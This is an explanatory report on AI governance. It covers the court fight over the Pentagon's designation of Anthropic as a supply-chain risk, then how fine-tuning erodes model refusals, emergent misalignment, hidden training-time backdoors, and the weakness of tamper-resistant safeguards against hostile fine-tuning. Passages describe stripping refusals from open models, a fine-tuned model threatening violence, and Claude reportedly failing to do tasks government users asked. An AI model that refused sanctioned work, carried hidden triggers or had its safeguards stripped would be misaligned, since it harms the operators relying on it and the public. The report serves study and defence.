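Michael gave the department's reasons in a memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do the first of these, which would give a supplier real power over a war. The government offered nothing to contradict that evidence. Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, it can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model also doesn't change through use. Someone has to train a newer Claude and install it in place of the old one, so the kind of drift Michael described could not happen to a copy already in service.

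The government largely gave up this part of its case. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes a filing in which Anthropic says Hegseth had abandoned the claim of an "operational veto". The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed copies.

Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under the statute. She pointed out that on 4 March, after the designation, Michael was still sending draft contract language and told Amodei that they were "very close". The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work. She found both facts hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

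### What Anthropic could put into the next version

In its later filings, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly train limits into a model before delivering it. This was a better argument than its earlier one, that Anthropic might interfere during an operation.

That argument succeeded in the other case. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the department had made two designations under different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The difference in the laws is part of the reason the rulings differ.

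| | Section 3252, for military systems | Section 4713, for federal procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court | District court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
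| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this reading depends on what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. RedState reports that Katsas accepted that Anthropic had acted with "noble intentions". But he thought the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contractual restrictions through training. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also relied on instances in which Claude had already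 failed to do what government users asked.

Both courts can be right, although the district court seems to contradict the other by finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the department. Anthropic can't enforce anything on the copy the department is running, but it can train the next version to refuse. The department's current copy is also still shaped by every choice Anthropic made before delivery.

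This describes the technology more accurately than Michael's memorandum does. An isolated network keeps a supplier from interfering remotely, but it does not protect against hidden misbehaviour already trained into the weights. If an outsider can plant such misbehaviour with a few hundred documents, a developer that controls the whole training run could do it far more easily. Neither court found that Anthropic had done so.

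Training would also be a clumsy way to enforce the two disputed limits. A user might give Claude an aerial photograph and ask which vehicles are missile launchers. The answer might go to an officer who decides whether to fire, or straight to an autonomous weapon, and the request could look the same. If it did, a model trained to refuse the weapon's request would also refuse the officer's. A contract can distinguish the two uses because it refers to what happens outside the model. This supports Anthropic's choice of a contractual limit, but it also makes the department's fear of a built-in limit more reasonable.

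However, the government told the district court that it worried about secret changes "regardless of" its contractual rights, so signing the contract wouldn't have removed that fear. Judge Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the ban by accepting the department's terms in February. If she is right, the refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation. But the D.C. Circuit's majority held that Anthropic was designated because of its refusal, not its public advocacy.

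### What the dissent objected to

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had stretched the law. In her view, "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts that are similarly subversive or deceptive. Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, she argued, and Anthropic had built its restrictions openly. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, which appears to be a slip.)

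The majority's reading covers a lot of ordinary software. National Law Review gives the example of a subscription service that can cut off a customer for not paying. The government could now call that a risk of being denied access. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a narrower purpose.

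The reading also covers Anthropic's competitors. Other developers train their assistants to refuse some requests too, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. That argument has some merit, because a company that publicly says it wants to prevent certain uses has a motive to prevent them. But a supplier that signs "all lawful uses" has the same technical power over its model's training, and may say less about how it uses that power. It could also introduce a fault by accident, so the department would be unwise to treat a signature as evidence about the weights.

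### What a customer can check or keep

A customer that can't control a model's training can still test the model before using it. The department's own staff and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model for security and performance. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and the department can reject the model.

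Testing of this kind should catch a model that openly refuses to discuss targets, but is much less likely to catch one that behaves normally until a rare combination of circumstances occurs, because the testers would have to think of that combination first. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Judge Lin gave more weight to the government's failure to discuss its own testing in the record, let alone explain why that testing fell short. This was a serious omission in a document meant to justify a permanent ban, though it doesn't prove that the tests were good enough.

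The department had other ways to protect itself. If its contract allowed, it could keep an approved version as a fallback, which would keep working even if the department and its supplier disagreed. That version would gradually become outdated, and any flaws in it would remain. The department could also use a second developer's model for the same task and investigate when the two models disagreed. Or it could require suppliers to disclose the restrictions they deliberately train into their models and to let its experts examine training records. This is plausible because Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to give outside evaluators some access of this kind.

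None of these methods would give the department certainty, and most would take time and money. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to the delay and expense of reviewing Claude system by system. That caution is understandable for a weapon or a command network, but it is harder to see why a tool for drafting routine documents needed the same treatment.

Isolation makes safety faults harder to find and fix, a drawback that neither side had much reason to emphasise in court. If Claude Gov developed a pattern of bad advice, as GPT-4o did in 2025, Anthropic would not see the conversations or complaints unless the department passed them on. The department's staff would have to recognise the fault, and a replacement model would have to go through testing before anyone could use it. A government that insists on complete control over a running model therefore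 takes on most of the work of monitoring it.

### Who is still bound by the ban

The August ruling rejected the order against all business with Anthropic, but the September ruling lets the department go on excluding Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on its behalf. For contractors, the ban covers products they use "as part of the performance" of a federal contract. National Law Review points out that this might or might not include an accounting tool that runs on Claude, or third-party software that contains it. Some firms may drop Anthropic's products entirely because that is simpler than working out which uses are banned.

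On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case over the supply chain label. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively applies to every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

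## Fine-tuning by parties other than the developer

The Department of War could run Claude Gov on its own terms but relied on Anthropic to change the weights. Many other organisations change a model's weights themselves by fine-tuning it. A hospital, for example, might train a general model on past discharge letters to make it write new ones in the same form. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's refusals, and the hospital may not notice.

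### How fine-tuning works and what it costs

Fine-tuning, like pre-training, adjusts a model's weights in response to its mistakes. It needs far fewer examples than pre-training because the model already handles language. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

A common cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights, LoRA might train one grid of 4,096 by 32 and another of 32 by 4,096. Multiplying these gives a full-sized grid of adjustments, which the software adds to the original. Together, the two narrow grids have about 262,000 weights, 1.6% as many as the original. Whoever fine-tunes the model can store them in a small separate file and remove them to get the original model back.

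The standard estimate is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Two process the token and four calculate how to adjust the weights. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and another party fine-tunes it on 5,400 examples of 500 tokens each, or 2.7 million tokens in total.

| Training | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
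| Pre-training | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.7 × 10^6) | 1.1 × 10^18 |

Fine-tuning takes less than one five-millionth of the computation that pre-training does. The ratio depends only on the number of tokens, because both rows have the same number of weights. LoRA needs roughly four operations per weight per token instead of six, because it doesn't calculate adjustments for the original weights. It also saves a lot of memory.

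Larger fine-tuning jobs still take little computation compared with pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained their models on about 550 billion tokens, and fine-tuning on 305 million tokens to try to restore the filtered biology knowledge took roughly 1/1,800 as much computation. Both examples are far below one third of the original computation, the threshold at which EU guidelines treat an adapter as the provider of a new model. The estimate covers only computing, and collecting good training examples may cost the adapter much more.

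### A fine-tuning service or a downloaded copy

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples to the developer, which trains a private version of the model and runs it for the customer. The customer never receives the weights. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it themselves without telling the developer.

| Measure | Who can take it on a fine-tuning service | Who can take it with downloaded weights |
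|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training examples | Adapter | Adapter |
| Screening the examples | Adapter and developer | Adapter |
| Mixing in safety examples | Adapter and developer | Adapter |
| Deciding when to stop training | Developer, within any settings it offers the adapter | Adapter |
| Testing the result before use | Adapter and developer | Adapter |
| Repairing the weights | Developer | Adapter |
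| Filtering and monitoring requests | Developer; the adapter within its own product | Whoever hosts the model |
| Withdrawing the model | Developer; the adapter can stop using it | Adapter or its host, for their own copy |

A developer needs to test the fine-tuned model as well as screen the training examples. It can reject a dataset full of instructions for crimes, but harmless examples can weaken refusals too. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes poisoned examples that make a model produce unsafe content only when a particular trigger appears.

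When fine-tuning is offered as a service, the developer also controls whether the tuned model continues to exist. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-service fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. From 6 January 2027, active customers will not be able to start new training jobs either. They can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026.

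A developer that hosts a fine-tuned model can shut it down if it turns out to be dangerous. If whoever fine-tuned the model downloaded the weights, the developer can only warn them. Some of OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will probably move to open-weight models, whose developers can't check the fine-tuned versions.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, soon after Meta's open Llama models and OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo made it widely available. They found that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets could weaken a model's safeguards, though less than deliberately harmful data did. Even a developer whose safety training was perfect therefore could not be sure that the versions its customers made would be safe.

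Later studies have found the same effect in newer models, but its size varies widely. Medical models are a useful case because their makers have good reason to want them safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compares II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. The medical version scored 4.50 for safety against the original's 5.60 at 8 billion weights, and 4.85 against 6.40 at 32 billion.

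*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a medical version of the model. In 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, the medical version made biased judgements in 13 pairs and the original in 6. Chance could plausibly explain that gap in so few pairs, but the medical version also did worse on every other safety measure in the study.

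*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall difference in safety between 14 medical models and their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models were safer and Meditron3 was less safe, while MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. A party that fine-tunes a model therefore can't predict the effect on safety from the subject of the training data.

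A party that fine-tunes a model and checks only its quality may not notice that it has become less safe. *SPQR* (2025) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, image generators often followed prompts as well as before and made pictures of equal or better quality, but harmful content reappeared.

Audio models produced the most extreme result. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87%. This is a worst case, since someone adapting a model for ordinary use wouldn't select data that way. The tuned models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them.

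That fits the idea that refusal is a fairly separate habit that training can weaken without removing much else. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several more detailed explanations. Safety training may act mainly on the first few words of an answer, or on a small share of the weights. Fine-tuning may also pull the model back towards what it learned in pre-training, which used far more data. More than one could be correct.

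### What happened to published models

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face. The table gives their results for seven versions of Llama-3.2-1B, in percentage points relative to Meta's own instruction-following version. A minus sign means the model got worse.

| Purpose of the fine-tuning | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | Safety note in the model's documentation |
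|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, using a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Calling software functions (APIGen) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | Yes |
| Calling software functions (v2-FC) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | No |
| Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | Yes |
| Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | No |
| Following instructions with written reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | No |
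| Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | Yes |

The model trained on a content-safety dataset lost the most safety, so a buyer can't rely on a dataset's name or a safety note to judge whether a model is safe. The model whose maker set out to remove refusals lost surprisingly little. The test may have missed some of the change, or the original model may not have refused reliably.

On average, the seven versions lost 3.1 points on harmful requests. Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points, but they also count the base model from before Meta's post-training. Four versions of another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had no average loss on harmful requests. They got worse mainly by refusing more harmless ones.

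These figures are rough. Han and Takahashi chose the models for variety and favoured well-documented ones, so the averages don't describe fine-tuned models in general. The three AI models they used as judges all agreed on only about 22% of the answers in one large sample. A loss of 14 or 30 points is harder to dismiss than a difference of one or two points, which means little.

*NeST* (2026) reports a larger average change across ten fine-tuned models. Jailbreaks worked 44.5% of the time on the original models and 53.8% after fine-tuning. For a version of Phi-4-mini tuned for Chinese reasoning and science, the rate rose from 25.7% to 58.0%.

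### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model then expressed a willingness to harm people in answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from weakened refusals, which matter mainly when a user asks for something harmful. A model with emergent misalignment may also give harmful answers to innocent questions.

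Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result with GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They used LoRA to train each model on 5,400 coding examples, once with insecure code and once with secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and that the speaker would threaten the other person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

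In one study, only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one run. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even with the smallest LoRA additions. Differences in training data may explain some of this disagreement, because other researchers have found stronger effects from medical and security data than from insecure code. Anyone fine-tuning a small model can't safely assume that it is immune.

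Researchers also disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Some think training strengthens a harmful persona that the model already contains, some think the model infers bad intentions from the examples, and others think the training process itself is responsible. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before narrow training could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. Someone with the original weights might therefore be able to identify likely misbehavior in advance, but a customer of a fine-tuning service couldn't.

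### Defences during and after fine-tuning

One defence is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as it trained and looked for the last one that showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment had appeared, this copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%.

Anyone who fine-tunes downloaded weights can save and test intermediate versions of the model. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't do this with GPT-4o, because OpenAI's service didn't give them those versions. Instead, they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to 3% of its previous value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the task performance.

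The evidence for adjusting the training schedule is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tried different schedules on one narrow task, and none of the runs that learned the task equally well behaved better. Stopping early may also hide the problem, because when Schreiber and Goldstein gave hostile prompts to the early copy of Qwen3-235B, it behaved much like the fully trained one.

Other defences have similar limits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites research in which three defences already used in production reduced misalignment, but it still appeared in particular contexts, some of them harmless. It also cites a study that varied the pre-training data in four ways, and narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment every time. The developer therefore can't count on its choice of pre-training data to protect every later version of the model.

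A party that fine-tunes a model can mix examples of proper refusals into its training data to counter the more common problem of the model losing its refusals. Safety training afterwards may repair only part of the damage. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless data reduced a model's misalignment score from 95 to 55, but its answer still contained stereotypes.

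*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software library for testing and repairing fine-tuned models. It groups the repairs into four kinds with different requirements.

| Repair | What the user needs | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the finished weights | The tuned model and earlier versions for comparison | A repaired model within seconds |
| Repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint | The original model and the adapter's training examples | A new tuned model after hours of training |
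| Training the model to forget harmful material | The tuned model, with examples of what to forget and what to keep | A retrained model |
| Adjusting activations while the model runs | A running model and data on which activations to adjust | Changed behaviour, with the same weights |

The developer of a downloaded model usually has neither the tuned weights nor the adapter's examples, so it can't make any of these repairs to the adapter's copy. It can publish tools for adapters to use, or try to build safeguards that resist modification.

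Repair can work well by at least one measure. *NeST* reports that its method cut the success rate of jailbreaks on the ten tuned models from 53.8% to 0.8%, far below the rate for the original models. The method's inventors produced that result, and it is useful only if the models still answer harmless questions. Seth and colleagues likewise warn against treating a higher refusal rate as proof of safety.

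### Who would notice the damage

A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write letters will probably check that the letters are accurate. It has little reason to ask the model about weapons or stalking, so it may never learn that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. The developer has tests for those subjects, but if the hospital downloaded the weights, the developer never sees the tuned model.

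A developer that offers a fine-tuning service can run its tests on the fine-tuned models, but it may misread the results. For example, a poison-control centre needs a model that answers questions about lethal doses, and such a model could look dangerous on a general safety test. The developer would have to ask the centre what the model is for.

Seth and colleagues conclude that whoever fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage. That party has the necessary access to the model but may not know to check it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) think most well-intentioned parties who fine-tune models are probably unaware of the problem. They also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup caused surprisingly large differences in safety results, so testing one version once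 could easily give false reassurance.

Under Barrett and colleagues' principle that risk tasks should go to whoever has the information or capability to do them, both the developer and the adapter have tasks. The developer could publish its safety tests along with the original model's results. The adapter could run those tests several times on both the original and the adapted model, and add tests that fit its own purpose. Either party may prefer to leave the expense to the other.

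Nobody seems to have counted how many adapters retest their models for safety. The nearest evidence comes from model cards, the documents that accompany published models. Han and Takahashi used a language model to screen 1,298 cards for fine-tuned versions of small models, and found that 147 (11%) mentioned any safety aim or measure. Among cards for versions of Llama-3.1-8B, 324 of 2,322 (14%) did. Both percentages are probably higher than the share of adapters who tested for safety, because a card could be counted for stating that its author had removed the model's refusals. A keyword search had also excluded many cards before this screening.

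Safety information is more common in the cards of popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, including many that came directly from their developers. About 75% of the cards had safety-specific fields, but these often contained general warnings that a model might produce harmful content, with no description of how it was tested. Chae and colleagues recommend that cards list the earlier models that shaped a model and report how it behaved in safety tests, and that adapters test again after any fine-tuning. Some adapters may already do this without reporting it in their cards.

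## Open-weight models and the safeguards that survive release

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who has a copy or what they do with it, such as whether a hospital has fine-tuned it. The developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. Afterwards, it depends on the companies that distribute and run the model.

### What the developer gives up

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it ran the model itself, but it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it published in August 2025. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper on open-weight models. If someone found a serious fault in the model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but users wouldn't have to install it.

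| Safeguard | Effect on someone who holds a copy |
|---|---|
| Identity checks, rate limits and account suspension | None, because the holder needs no account |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Work only if the holder chooses to run them |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer receives no logs |
| Corrections | Work only if the holder installs the new version |
| Recall | Impossible |
| Refusals learned in post-training | Remain until someone trains them away |
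| Knowledge left out of the training data | Stays missing until someone supplies it |
| Licence terms | Bind the holder in law but don't stop the model from running |

Some developers publish filters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, to go with their models. The filters mainly help application builders who want a safe product.

People already modify open models to cause harm. Casper and colleagues report that people have deliberately disabled the safeguards on thousands of open-weight language models, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

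Honest users face a different problem. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to every product built on it, and that each product's maker has to decide separately whether to install a fix. (Concordia AI works on AI safety, and Z.AI is a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models.)

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can't take them back once they are published. A developer that is unsure about a model's dangers therefore has a good reason to wait.

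### How developers try to make safeguards resist tampering

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, and fine-tuning can undo it quickly. Unlearning methods try to go further and make the model bad at a dangerous subject. In one version, training raises the model's error on a "forget set" of text about that subject while keeping its performance steady on a "retain set" of other text. The developer hopes an attacker will then have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

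*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR, a method that adds simulated attacks to this process. TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training software fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, measures how far the safeguard has failed, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would weaken the safeguard less. It repeats this many times with different attacks.

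In simplified notation, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

a × E[H(A(θ))] + b × R(θ)

Here A is a simulated attack chosen at random, and A(θ) is the model after that attack. H is a penalty that is high when the attack has worked, and E is the average over all the attacks. R measures damage to the model's ordinary abilities. The developer sets a and b to balance resisting attacks against preserving those abilities. Without R, the software could replace the weights with random noise, which would resist every attack but leave the model useless.

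R combines the model's error in predicting harmless text with a measure of how much its activations on that text have changed. The second part discourages changes to how the model internally produces abilities that the developer wants to keep.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a whole attack may not be feasible. As an approximation, TAR computes the change that would improve the attacked model and applies it to the original weights.

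The choice of H mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose H to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error jumped in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again, so an attacker who kept going would have succeeded. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens, which is close to guessing. This eventually worked at every step of the simulated attack.

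"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in its training. The paper reported that TAR's safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps and were far more resistant than 12 earlier safeguards, at a similar level of general ability. The tests assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might stop after 500 steps.

### Why later tests lowered confidence

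Defences have tended to do worse when other researchers test them. According to Casper and colleagues, defences in such tests have withstood at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and leading unlearning methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

Concordia AI and Z.AI cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model a scientific subject, so the unlearning must have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

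Comparing defences used to be difficult because each research team chose its own attacks and measures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each attack, because a defence that blocks one setting may fail against another and an attacker needs only one that works. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

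They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on each. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened in different ways, one of them with TAR.

This is strong evidence against relying on hardened refusals. It is weaker evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material, since Hossain and colleagues did not focus on such models. A convincing answer can also be wrong, so a high score doesn't prove that the answer would help a criminal.

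Filtering the pre-training data currently seems to protect an open-weight model better than anything a developer does afterwards. Casper and colleagues suggest that training for tamper resistance might work better if developers trained for longer, started during pre-training, or simulated a wider range of attacks. Even then the protection might be modest, because by their estimate thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

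### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If a developer can't stop people from modifying its model, it should find out what a modified version could do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. For this test, Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker would have technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

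OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It published only an outline of these methods and kept the modified weights private.

The comparison model was a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse biology questions. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats.

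| Biology test | What it measures | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how, in multiple-choice questions | 80% | One point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Below o3 and the experts |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Below o3, above the experts |
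| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, using unpublished procedures | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Below o3 and the experts |

The released model scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, so a developer that tested only this version would not have learned how much knowledge the model contained.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

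Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice cybersecurity challenges, but its scores on professional-level challenges hardly changed. Every model they tested failed every attempt in five simulated computer networks unless it received hints. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but one trying to break into a live system probably couldn't.

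OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that even the modified model was below High in both areas. Another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study could have erred in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss-120b added to what people could already download. But their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try further pre-training on biology, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

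METR (2025) reviewed the methods at OpenAI's invitation and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight. METR considers one urgent recommendation, to publish clear criteria for rating a model as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far below the threshold the modified model fell.

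The review also had a narrow scope, since OpenAI asked only for improvements it could make within 14 working days. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The study's assumptions about the attacker also excluded some plausible cases, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result for others to build on.

Even so, few developers have reported anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. The documentation for six families mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety. Only the documentation for gpt-oss included tests of what happens after tampering, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance, staged release or tracing. Some developers may have taken these measures without reporting them. *The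 Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found little public evidence that leading developers test their open models with the safeguards removed.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much danger a release adds depends partly on what people can already use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports a later Epoch estimate of six months to a year.

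On some tests, open-weight models have caught up with closed ones, at least for a time. Zhang notes that in December 2025 the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on many well-known reasoning tests. Epoch's estimates predate closed models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and they don't measure dangerous abilities specifically.

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find serious flaws in widely used software, and open models are nine months behind. During those nine months, the closed model's developer can limit misuse with filters and account checks while software companies look for the flaws and repair them. After that, anyone may be able to download an open model with a similar ability and no such limits.

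Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. This is sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. But small increases can add up over a series of releases. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, each can truthfully say it added only four points, although together they added 20. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

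### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can keep its usual controls for longer by offering hosted access before it publishes the weights. Z.AI did this in 2026 with GLM-5.3, citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the framework that Z.AI co-wrote, which doesn't include the partners' findings.

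Hosted access lets a developer see unexpected uses and fix faults before it releases the weights. It is less likely to expose attackers who are willing to wait for the release, so its main benefits are probably catching accidental problems and giving defenders early access.

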